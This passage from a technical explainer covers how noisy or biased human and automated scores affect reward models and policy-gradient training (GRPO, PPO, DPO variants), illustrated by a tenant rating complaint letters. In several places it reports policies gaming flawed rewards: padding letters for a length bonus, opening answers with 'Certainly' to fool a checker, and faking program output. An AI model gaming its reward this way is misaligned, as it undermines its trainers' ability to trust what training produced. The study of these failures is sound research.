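Now suppose the tenant records every choice correctly, but for one pair in five she takes the longer letter without judging either. For the other pairs, she picks the better letter 90% of the time. If the letters in each pair differ by one paragraph, she picks the better letter 92% of the time when it is longer and 72% of the time when it is shorter.

A reward based on quality and length fits both figures exactly, with 1.69 for being the better letter and 0.75 for the extra paragraph. If the model extends this bonus to longer letters, three added paragraphs are worth 2.25, more than the difference in quality. The policy can add paragraphs much more easily than write a better letter.

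If the better letter is longer in half the pairs, the tenant's choices are right 82% of the time on average, compared with 74% in the example with random flips. The data with fewer mistakes therefore produce the worse reward. Testing the reward on more of her choices would not reveal the problem, because the bonus would count as correct.

Tone and agreement affect scores in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have done. If the tenant scores a letter higher because it repeats her view that the landlord is lazy, her score gives the reward model no evidence that she only wanted her boiler mended.

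Training methods designed to correct for random labelling errors can do worse than uncorrected methods when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared training methods on dialogue data with two kinds of false labels, random flips and flips that favoured the shorter reply. When at least 20% of the labels were flipped to favour the shorter reply, Dr.DPO, which explicitly models noise, was less accurate than the ordinary method it was meant to improve.

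Some patterns in the scores don't come from the teacher. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that nobody noticed for months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

### Telling RAM from ROM

A reward model may also fail to connect the response with the prompt. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for this called Contrast Instructions, which pairs similar questions that have different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. For the RAM question, the reward model should score "Random Access Memory" higher than "Read-Only Memory" (response consistency). It should also score "Random Access Memory" higher for the RAM question than for the ROM question (instruction consistency).

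Shen and colleagues found such pairs automatically in data on technical questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as a reward model on the same kinds of data. For comparison, three of the researchers judged 100 examples and took a majority vote.

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
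| Standard reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| With both fixes | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

On ordinary test pairs, the standard reward model was right 75.6% of the time. Each pair contains two answers to the same question, both usually on topic, so a model can do well by learning what a good answer looks like without relying much on the question. For the tenant, such a model might give a letter with a legal deadline the same reward whether or not she had been able to find the deadline.

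The low instruction consistency is less worrying. Bradley-Terry training does not constrain the reward offset between prompts, so it does not teach the model to reward an answer more under the right question than under a wrong one. This does little harm if the update compares only responses to the same prompt.

One of the two fixes replaced words in the training answers with synonyms. The other averaged each example's reward with the rewards of very similar training examples. Both helped a little and needed no extra labels.

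To test whether the reward model's consistency affected the chatbot, Shen and colleagues trained one chatbot with the standard reward model and another with a reward model fine-tuned on contrast examples. Human raters compared the two chatbots' answers to 500 technical questions. They preferred the chatbot trained with the more consistent reward model 42.2% of the time, preferred the other chatbot 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. They also found its answers more useful (57.8% against 50.9%) but hardly more factual (50.0% against 49.1%).

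The difference in preferences is too large to be due to chance. But the better reward model had trained on examples in the test's format, so its advantage may come partly from the extra training data. The experiment did not test whether the two fixes would improve a chatbot.

The LLaMA reward model is now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current models. *reWordBench* (2025) tests the opposite property, which is whether a reward model keeps its ranking when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. It applies 28 changes, such as putting quotation marks around the text or converting it to speech and back. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), even minor edits caused large drops in accuracy. Some of the changes can alter the meaning slightly, so part of the drop may be justified. Still, even if the tenant's scores were perfectly stable, the reward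 for the same letter could depend on its punctuation.

### Scoring again

The most direct way to correct random mistakes is to ask about the same pair again. If the tenant picks the better letter 80% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of three choices is right about 90% of the time. This works with one teacher if she has forgotten her earlier answers and her opinion hasn't changed. But she could judge three times as many new pairs with the same effort. New pairs are usually a better use of her time because the reward model combines evidence across letters, though a few repeats are useful for measuring her consistency.

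Those repeats also allow another correction. If they show that she records the wrong choice at a rate f, the developer can replace σ in the loss with f + (1 − 2f)σ. With f = 20%, a recorded preference of 74% then leads back to the original gap of 2.20. The correction requires a good estimate of f, though. If f is really 10% and the developer enters 20%, the corrected model can't predict a recorded preference above 80%, so the gap for any pair with a higher one will grow as large as training allows.

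Asking the tenant to explain a choice is a weaker check than it seems. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and justify their choices. In 200 cases, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not object 91% of the time. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as specific and accurate. The page displayed only one response, so the tenant would probably do better with both letters in front of her.

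### Estimating who is reliable

When several people judge the same pairs of responses, their agreement can show whose judgement to trust. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates together. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method to create Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO assumes that every pair has a true answer t, which is either one of the two responses or a tie. Each rater j has a table C_j(t, k), which gives the probability that they answer k when the true answer is t.

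The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses the current tables to estimate the probability of each true answer for pair i:

γ_i(t) ∝ π_t × product over raters j of C_j(t, y_ij)

Here y_ij is rater j's answer and π_t is how common answer t is overall. The method then uses these probabilities to recalculate each rater's table, by counting how often the rater answered k on pairs where the truth is probably t. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

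Suppose there are no ties, one rater is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. The first rater picks the friendly letter and the other two pick the stiff one. The odds in favour of the friendly letter are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the first rater's choice outweighs the majority's.

RGPO drops the pairs whose most likely answer is a tie and gives the others a weight based on agreement. It calculates the share P of reliability-weighted votes for each side and the entropy H = −Σ P log₂ P, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The weight is

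½ × (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

With λ = 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split between equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.51, so close votes still count more than half as much as unanimous ones.

The weighted pairs go into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the Bradley-Terry model without a separate reward model. DPO's reward for response y to prompt x is β × ln(P_new(y|x) / P_old(y|x)), where β is a constant. Raising the probability of a response therefore also raises its reward.

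Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on 10,461 pairs judged by 227 people. These are win rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO, all raters equal | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO, without low-confidence pairs | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
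| RGPO without weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating reliability, and the weights added about a point. Leaving out doubtful pairs probably helped too, since RGPO classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for an equal vote. Across all 12 combinations of two datasets, two models and three training methods, RGPO improved the length-adjusted result in every one and Arena-Hard in 10.

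In one of those combinations, an algorithm called SimPO cut the Llama model's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the win rate still fell to 26.1%. Language models also judge the responses on both benchmarks, so these results don't show that the people who labelled the data would prefer the new responses.

RGPO needs several raters, so it fails with one teacher. If only the tenant judges the letters, her vote is always unanimous, so H is always 0 and every pair has the same weight. It is also impossible to estimate her error rates from her choices alone, because she may have picked the stiff letter by mistake or because she prefers it.

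There is a partial way round this. One of Huang and colleagues' datasets did not identify its raters, so they treated each position in the list of labels as a separate rater. The tenant could similarly judge the same pairs in three sessions and treat each session as a rater. This might expose an evening when she was tired, but not a taste for long letters that she has in every session. The same problem arises in groups. If four out of five raters favour long answers, the algorithm will treat the fifth as unreliable.

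One teacher can record how sure she is and give doubtful pairs less weight, which helped modestly in the third row of the table. But if every close pair were removed, the reward would only separate polite letters from insulting ones. Removing inconsistent raters carries a similar risk, since some of those whom Ghafouri and colleagues classed as inconsistent may have been making finer distinctions.

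### Sending only the hard cases to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label the easy pairs and saves human effort for the rest.

1. GPT-4o picks the better response in every pair, following written instructions.
2. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from these labels. The method then sorts the pairs by how far the reward model puts the labelled winner ahead of the loser.
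3. At the top of the list, GPT-4o's labels are mostly right. At the very bottom, the reward model strongly prefers the labelled loser, and the method swaps those labels without asking anyone.
4. People label a batch of pairs next to the swapped ones, where mistakes are common.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated several times, and from GPT-4o's labels in the more reliable part of the list. Then the sorting starts again.

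On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4o's labels alone gave 74.7% accuracy. After several cycles with human labels for 6% of the data, accuracy reached 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the data. Xu and colleagues then used the reward models to label all the data and trained policies with DPO. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the resulting dialogue model beat the starting model 58.1% of the time. The figure was 55.7% for a policy trained entirely on human labels and 52.5% for one trained with human labels on a random 6% of the data.

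Accuracy depended heavily on the repetition and the removal of doubtful pairs. In a separate test on the dialogue data, accuracy after five cycles was 87.7% with the full method, 75.8% when Xu and colleagues kept the human labels but turned off both steps, and 75.7% with no human labels.

This method works with one teacher, but it treats her labels as correct. It sends her the hardest pairs, where she is least consistent, and in this test it counted each answer four times, so any mistake was also counted four times. The automatic swaps add another risk: if a tenant dislikes legal claims that most people would welcome, the swaps may overrule the few labels that matched her taste.

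The accuracy figures also suggest that the human labels in the test were unusually consistent. Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on Anthropic's data. As with the experts who judged research reports, agreement that low limits how often any model can match one person's choices, here to about 75%. A model that reaches 89.6% is probably predicting something more consistent than a person's fresh judgement, so the saving with a real teacher could be smaller.

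### Checking claims against records

A developer can check a teacher's factual judgements against evidence instead of another person's opinion. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, did this for a customer-support agent that answers questions about a company's referral programme. They wanted to train the agent on human operators' replies, but the operators could see records that the agent could not. An AI checker split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and found that the material available to the agent fully supported only 74.8% of them. The unsupported claims were not necessarily false, since about half involved missing or incomplete customer records.

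Stoianov and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent for two things. Precision, p, measures how well the evidence the agent has looked up supports its claims. Coverage, c, measures how much of the operator's verified content the answer includes. The core of the final reward is

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

with a small bonus for finding the relevant documents and penalties for breaking rules or ignoring the customer's request. In a letter for the tenant with p = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the core would be 0.52. Deleting an invented deadline might raise p to 1 and the core to 0.65. Adding a second invented claim would lower it, even if the tenant liked how firm it sounded.

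Earlier versions of the reward show what each part does. The last two rows combine precision and coverage using their harmonic mean:

| Reward | Answers flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules | Responses that addressed the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Both, using all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
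| Both, using verified claims only | 32.5% | 68.3% |

Leaving out the unverified claims reduced the share of flagged answers by 6.6 points, but the agent also addressed fewer customers' needs. With the final reward, 8.6% of answers were flagged, compared with 13.6% for an agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5.

In a live trial, the new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's old bot. Fewer customers came back within 48 hours, so the new agent was probably not just ending conversations early. But the trial doesn't show how much the verified claims contributed, because the old bot followed fixed procedures and the new system also had a better knowledge base.

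Human checks on such a system can go wrong for mundane reasons. When Stoianov and colleagues compared their AI judge with human reviewers on 1,025 answers, they found that the reviewers had complained about 139 of them because the reviewing page garbled currency symbols that the agent had written correctly.

A developer with a single teacher can still check an answer's claims, because that needs no second rater. If the teacher gave an 8 to a letter with an invented legal deadline for the tenant, the developer could look up the real deadline and overrule the score. No record would show whether the letter is friendly enough, though. Stoianov and colleagues tried to reward style by comparing answers with templates of good operator replies. An AI judge preferred the style-trained agent's answers 74.2% of the time, but in a live trial that agent closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator,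 compared with 84.4% for the agent trained with the final reward.

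## How scores change the model

The update algorithm turns rewards into changes to the policy's weights, whether those rewards are the teacher's own scores or a reward model's predictions. Some scoring errors cancel out in this step, while others affect what the policy learns.

### The policy gradient

For one prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives to a letter y, and let r(y) be that letter's reward. The policy's average reward is

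V = Σ p(y) r(y)

where the sum covers every letter the policy could write. The gradient ∇V lists how much V would change if each weight rose slightly. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

∇V = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible letters. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇ln p(y), so

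∇V = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ln p(y)

The right-hand side is the average of r(y) ∇ln p(y) over letters that the current policy writes, so the sampled letters have to be on-policy. Four of them give a rough estimate of the average. The algorithm changes the weights by this estimate multiplied by a small number, the learning rate.

A letter's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ln p(y) is a sum over tokens. The update multiplies every token's term in that sum by the whole letter's reward. If a letter that scores 8 contains one clumsy sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely too.

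### The baseline

With scores of 8, 5, 5 and 2 and no baseline, the update would try to make all four letters more likely, including the worst one. Over many samples this would still work, because the best letters get the strongest increase and probabilities have to add up to 1. With only four letters, the update mostly reinforces whatever the policy happened to write.

Subtracting a baseline b from each score fixes this without changing the average update. The baseline's contribution is b Σ p(y) ∇ln p(y) = b Σ ∇p(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. This works for any b that doesn't depend on the letter.

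The average of the four scores depends slightly on each letter because it includes that letter's own score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) compares this baseline with a leave-one-out version, which averages only the other three scores. With the leave-one-out baseline, the letter with an 8 gets 8 − 4 = 4 instead of 8 − 5 = 3. For every letter in a group of four, the simpler baseline gives three quarters of the leave-one-out value, so it only makes the update smaller.

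### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

If a developer makes several updates from one set of scores, only the first is strictly on-policy. The algorithm corrects for this in later updates by weighting each token by ρ, its new probability divided by its old one. These ratios can become very large, which is why Mukherjee and colleagues avoided them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, limits their effect by maximising the average of

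min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here A is the advantage, the reward minus the baseline, and "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the objective gives no further incentive to raise a token's probability in a good letter once it has risen by 20%, or to lower it in a bad letter once it has fallen by 20%. Before the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect on that update.

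The 20% clipping limit applies to each token separately, so the probability of a whole letter can change by much more. If an update raises the probability of each token in a 200-token letter by 1%, no token is near the limit, but the whole letter becomes 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3 times as likely.

PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second model that learns to predict the reward. A few hundred scores from one teacher would be little to train a critic on. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, compares the responses to one prompt with each other instead:

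A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Developers first used GRPO mainly for tasks with right and wrong answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) argues that GRPO also suits open-ended writing because it can use scores on a continuous scale.

*Think Natively* (2025) gives the full objective, which keeps PPO's clipping and subtracts a penalty of β × KL. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the policy before training. It is the average of ln(p_new/p_ref) over the new policy's letters and is zero if the two models are identical.

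With unstandardised scores, the policy that best balances reward and penalty has a simple form:

p_new(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose scores are out of 100 and β is 10 points. If one letter scores 10 points more than another, training multiplies its likelihood relative to the other by e, or about 2.7. If the tenant habitually adds 5 points per extra paragraph, three extra paragraphs multiply a letter's relative likelihood by about 4.5, regardless of its quality. The penalty therefore limits the effect of a bad scoring habit but doesn't eliminate it. The limit also depends on keeping the same reference model. If a developer replaces it with the latest policy after each round, the factor of 4.5 compounds and exceeds 400 after four rounds.

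### Random errors and scoring habits

A score can be split into three parts: the letter's real value q(y), a habit c(y) that depends on the letter, such as the bonus for paragraphs, and a random error e. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the average update is

∇(average q) + ∇(average c)

The random error averages out because it is equally likely to raise or lower any given letter. The habit remains, and the update increases it in the same way it increases quality.

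Random errors still make each update less precise. If the letters' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 17, near the top of the plausible range for human raters, the variance of the advantages rises from 100 to 389. The tenant would then need about 3.9 times as many letters for an equally precise update. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, she would need 1.25 times as many.

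GRPO complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which errors increase. With an error of 17 points, the standard deviation in a large group is about 20 instead of 10, so the average advantages are only half as large. The average update for that prompt keeps the same direction, but prompts where the letters differ little lose more of their influence than prompts where they differ a lot.

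### One prompt, scored twice

Suppose the tenant scores four letters, then scores them again two weeks later without looking at her earlier scores:

| Letter | First score | GRPO advantage | Second score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −1.34 | 55 | −0.11 |
| B | 50 | −0.45 | 45 | −0.99 |
| C | 60 | 0.45 | 50 | −0.55 |
| D | 70 | 1.34 | 75 | 1.65 |

The first set of scores makes letter C more likely, and the second makes it less likely. Letter A is clearly the worst under the first set but almost neutral under the second. Only letter D is affected similarly by both sets.

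If the first scores are the true ones and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that a letter gets a push in the wrong direction is:

| Error on each score | Letter C pushed down | Letter D pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 8 points | 24% | 2% |
| 17 points | 37% | 15% |

Even with an error of 17 points, an update usually moves the best letter in the right direction. A single update is unreliable for the middle letters, but C still goes up more often than down, so it should move in the right direction over many prompts.

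### Four equally good letters

Suppose all four letters deserve 60, but the tenant gives them 59, 61, 60 and 62. The mean is 60.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the advantages are −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34. These are as large as the advantages for letters that really differ by 30 points, although they come entirely from error. If the scores are 60, 60, 60 and 61, the last letter gets an advantage of 1.73 for scoring one point more than the others.

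Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, avoids this. The advantages stay in points, so the largest is 1.5 for the equal letters and 15 for the unequal ones. A developer could also add the tenant's typical error, say 10 points, to the standard deviation before dividing. The largest advantage would then be 0.13 for the equal letters and 0.71 for the unequal ones. The tenant could also help by giving the same score to letters she can't tell apart, since four identical scores produce no update.

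Groups of answers of similar quality may become common as training goes on. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) used GRPO to train a model on counting problems, with a program checking eight answers to each. All eight answers got the same reward for 26–29% of problems in the first 25 updates and 61–70% in the last 25. Because their rewards were identical, these groups produced no update. A person scoring eight similar letters on a 100-point scale would rarely give them all the same score, so many of the later updates could mostly reflect errors in her scoring.

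### A stricter day

If the tenant scores all four letters for a prompt on the same strict day, the baseline cancels the shift in her scores. GRPO also cancels a change of scale, because halving all her scores would halve their standard deviation too. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about any reward of the form a × score + b, where a > 0.

The shift no longer cancels if she scores A and B on Monday and C and D on Friday, when she is 15 points stricter. The scores become 40, 50, 45 and 55. B's advantage is now 0.45 and C's is −0.45, although C is better. If she tends to leave the long letters until Friday, her strictness depends on a letter's length, and the policy will learn to write short letters.

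A baseline shared across sittings causes a different problem. Suppose the algorithm subtracts 55, her long-run average, and she scores all four letters on the strict Friday. Her scores of 25, 35, 45 and 55 give advantages of −30, −20, −10 and 0 points. The update discourages three letters and doesn't encourage the best. This error would average out over many samples, because lowering every score equally has the same effect as choosing a bad baseline. But the average squared advantage rises from 125 to 350, so she would need about 2.8 times as many letters for the same precision. Scoring all the letters for a prompt in one sitting and comparing them only with each other avoids both problems.

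Automatic checkers also make the same error on several responses to a prompt. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between errors on responses to the same prompt, perhaps partly because some problems are harder than others. If a teacher's errors were equally correlated, subtracting the mean score for each prompt would remove about half of the errors' variance.

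### When each response simply passes or fails

Most research on wrong rewards uses a simpler kind of score. A checker gives 1 to a response it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. If it accepts a share f⁺ of bad responses and rejects a share f⁻ of good ones, the average reward is 1 − f⁻ for a good response and f⁺ for a bad one. The difference is

J = 1 − f⁺ − f⁻

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses.

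Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. If b is the share of bad responses the policy gives to a prompt, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then b changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

Bad responses gradually disappear when J is positive and become dominant when it is negative. When J is zero, training favors neither good nor bad responses on average. Scoring errors should therefore slow improvement but not reverse it as long as J stays above zero. Rad and colleagues saw the predicted switch from improvement to decline when they trained a small model to write Python code.

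The slowdown can be large, though. Once bad responses are rare, cutting their share to a tenth takes about ten times as many updates in total if the checker sometimes rejects good responses, and about three times as many if it never does. The theory also assumes that the policy already produces some good responses, because the update can only amplify what the policy produces. It predicts that if several responses are equally good, the one most likely at the start eventually replaces the others, so some mode collapse may happen even with perfect scores.

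El Mansouri and colleagues concluded instead that wrong rewards lower the final result however long training lasts. The two analyses differ over the KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues left out of their main one. In a simple case without GRPO's division, suppose the reference model writes good letters half the time and β is 0.5. With a perfect checker, the odds of a good letter become e² to 1, or 88%. With J = 0.5 they become e to 1, or 73%, and more training doesn't help because the penalty keeps pulling the policy back toward the reference model. So the penalty, which limits the damage from a bad habit, also makes random errors more harmful.

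J can also describe a human teacher's errors. Suppose the tenant accepts letters she scores above average, and the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. An error of 8 points would put 21% of letters on the wrong side of the average, giving J = 0.57. An error of 17 points would misplace 33%, giving J = 0.34. Her mistakes would mostly affect letters close to average, while the experiments below reverse rewards equally often for responses of any quality. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much harm her errors would do at the same J.

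### Experiments with random errors

El Mansouri and colleagues trained five small models on maths problems and deliberately reversed some of the rewards. These are the percentages of problems the models solved after training:

| Wrong rewards | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 65.7 | 48.9 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| 10% of bad answers accepted, 20% of good ones rejected | 69.4 | 59.8 | 39.7 | 51.0 | 39.5 |
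| 30% of bad answers accepted, 40% of good ones rejected | 62.2 | 50.2 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 24.9 |

The first two models had easier problems than the other three, so only comparisons within a column are fair. With the same errors, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, while Qwen3-4B lost more than half its accuracy, so a developer can't predict the damage from a teacher's error rate alone. The main runs used a KL penalty and no clipping. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that restoring clipping in a short test improved training with wrong rewards by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that clipping steadied the updates but didn't remove the need to correct for the errors.

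Their correction subtracts f⁺ from each reward and divides by J. In the second row, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, which is higher than training on perfect rewards achieved. But in Dr. GRPO the baseline cancels the subtraction, so the correction only makes the update larger relative to the KL penalty. The original settings probably kept the updates too small for that model. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed another correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. It needs only the rate at which the checker rejects good answers, which they estimated by having a second checker review some of the rejections. A teacher could estimate her own rate similarly by rereading a tenth of the letters she rejected.

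Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters how errors are distributed. They trained models to write short programs and reversed the test results either for every response to a prompt at once or for individual responses. These are the average final scores on new problems, out of 100:

| Wrong rewards | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
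| None | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All responses reversed for 10% of prompts | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| 10% of single responses reversed | 86.3 | 83.5 |

Errors on single responses, like those a teacher makes when she misreads one letter, did more harm than reversing every reward. This may be partly because, when all the responses are good, reversing every reward makes them all zero and produces no update, whereas reversing one gives that response a large negative advantage. However, some of these figures come from only one or two training runs.

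Plesner and colleagues also show that losing a comparison is better than reversing it. Suppose one checker reverses all its verdicts for 20% of prompts. For each prompt, a second checker has a 20% chance of accepting every bad response and an independent 20% chance of rejecting every good one. Both checkers have the same error rates, but the second keeps the correct comparison for 64% of prompts, loses it for 32% and reverses it for only 4%. The average update is 60% of the correct size in both cases, but the second checker's updates have half the variance. This is another reason for the tenant to record a tie when she can't choose.

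In their results, training looks very tolerant of errors that reverse the rewards for whole prompts. Qwen3 8B lost less than 1 point with up to 20% of prompts affected and 2 points with 30%, although the uncertainty range at 20% includes a loss of almost 3 points. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate.

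The tolerance may partly be a feature of Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used. One Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a maths test when trained with random rewards and 29.1 when trained with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems.

None of these language-model experiments used a human teacher or added errors to scores out of 100. Plesner and colleagues did add numerical errors to the rewards in a toy problem, where a policy searched for the lowest point of a hilly surface. Some of the runs with errors escaped a local dip where the error-free runs stayed stuck, but this is little evidence of how such errors would affect a model learning to write letters.

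### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random scoring errors with scoring errors that depend on the response. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four responses per problem. Accepting up to 50% of wrong answers at random, or rejecting up to 50% of right ones, mostly just slowed learning.

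When the checker instead accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its responses with it. It still did most sums correctly, but its progress stopped early, because once all four responses contain the word, they get the same reward and the update is zero. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like a program and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with a correct checker.

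The model's accuracy could collapse even if the checker rarely made the mistake at the start of training, because the update makes the responses that trigger it more common. A low error rate on the first round's letters is therefore only weak evidence that later scores will be reliable. Suppose the tenant gives high scores to letters that cite a precise legal deadline, whether or not the deadline is real. Few early letters may do this, so a test of her scoring would find few mistakes. But each high score for such a letter makes the policy more likely to cite a deadline in later ones.

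A word that fooled the checker only half the time did not spread through the model's answers, probably because correct answers received more reward. The model also learned to avoid wrong rejections by switching to Chinese when the checker rejected every correct answer in English. Similarly, if a tenant scoring letters unfairly marked down bullet points, the model would probably learn to write letters without them, which would do far less harm than rewarding invented law.

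The word tests are artificial, but Gupta and Joshi found the same pattern across the studies they reviewed. How often a checker was wrong mattered less than whether the policy could find and repeat the mistake. A teacher's scores differ from a pass or fail, since she can mark down a letter for invented law and still like its tone. A fixed bonus for a habit would be most dangerous when it is larger than the differences in quality between the letters.

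### How far to move on one set of scores

The batch size is the number of responses used for each update. Egashira and colleagues used 256, and Chaudhry used 64. The tenant's 400 letters would be enough for one full update with a batch size of 256, or six with a batch size of 64. She could make twenty updates with 20 letters each, but each update would be much noisier. If the learning rate is low enough that the policy hardly changes between updates, the twenty small steps add up to about the same movement as one large step in their average direction.

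The learning rate and the total number of letters therefore matter more than how a developer divides them into batches. If the learning rate is η and the tenant scores N letters, the useful movement grows with η × N and the random movement caused by scoring errors grows with η × √N. Halving the rate and scoring twice as many letters gives the same useful movement with about 30% less random movement.

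Reusing scores doesn't have this advantage. If the algorithm goes over the second set of scores in the example above four times, it pushes letter C down four times because of the same mistake. The useful movement and the error both grow about fourfold, whereas with four new sets of scores the random part of the error would only double. Clipping eventually stops the repeated push, but it stops correct pushes too. One update per set is the safest choice when scores are unreliable, and a developer who has to reuse scores should at least lower the learning rate.

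Random updates can make a model worse. As a control, Chaudhry gave the counting model random rewards for 300 updates, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and no KL penalty, and its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. This was a single run, but it fits the idea that updates based only on error can damage a model even when they have no average direction. The damage can also extend beyond the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' experiments, uncorrected errors lowered a Llama model's score on general science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%.

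### GRPO compared with copying the accepted responses

A developer could skip advantages, keep the responses the teacher accepts, and train the model to imitate them. If the current model generated the responses, this is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for accepted responses, 0 for the rest, and no baseline. Li and colleagues found in 2016 that imitation and a simple policy gradient worked about equally well for choosing short answers.

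Chaudhry's main experiment, published in October 2026, compared imitation with GRPO on the counting problems. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the rewards came from a program that checked the answers, so no human scored anything. On 73 training problems that the model could sometimes solve, the results on 300 new problems were:

| Training | Responses sampled | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3% |
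| Imitation, one round | 14,016 | 66.9% |
| Imitation, three rounds with fresh responses | 14,016 | 70.1% |
| GRPO, 300 updates with fresh responses | 19,200 | 77.8% |

Using fresh responses in three rounds raised imitation's accuracy by 3.2 points, and GRPO added a further 7.7. The 3.2-point gain is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 6.2 points, and testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry also added the three-round test after seeing the other results, and the three-round version took more training steps than the one-round version.

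GRPO's lead is more certain, with an interval of 3.7 to 11.7 points, but it has several possible causes. GRPO learned from wrong answers as well as right ones, compared answers to the same problem, and used new responses for every update. It also had a higher learning rate and used more responses. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. GRPO mainly made the model more reliable on its first attempt, rather than teaching it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98% of the 100 problems tested this way, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

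If a teacher spent one minute on each response, scoring GRPO's 19,200 responses would take her 320 hours, and she would have to score a new batch of 64 before each of the 300 updates. Three rounds would be much easier to organise, though scoring their 14,016 responses would still take 234 hours. GRPO's lead might also change with human scores. Imitation copies every letter the teacher wrongly accepts, but GRPO, unlike imitation, can make a full-sized update from a one-point difference between equally good letters.

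## Whether the reward holds from round to round

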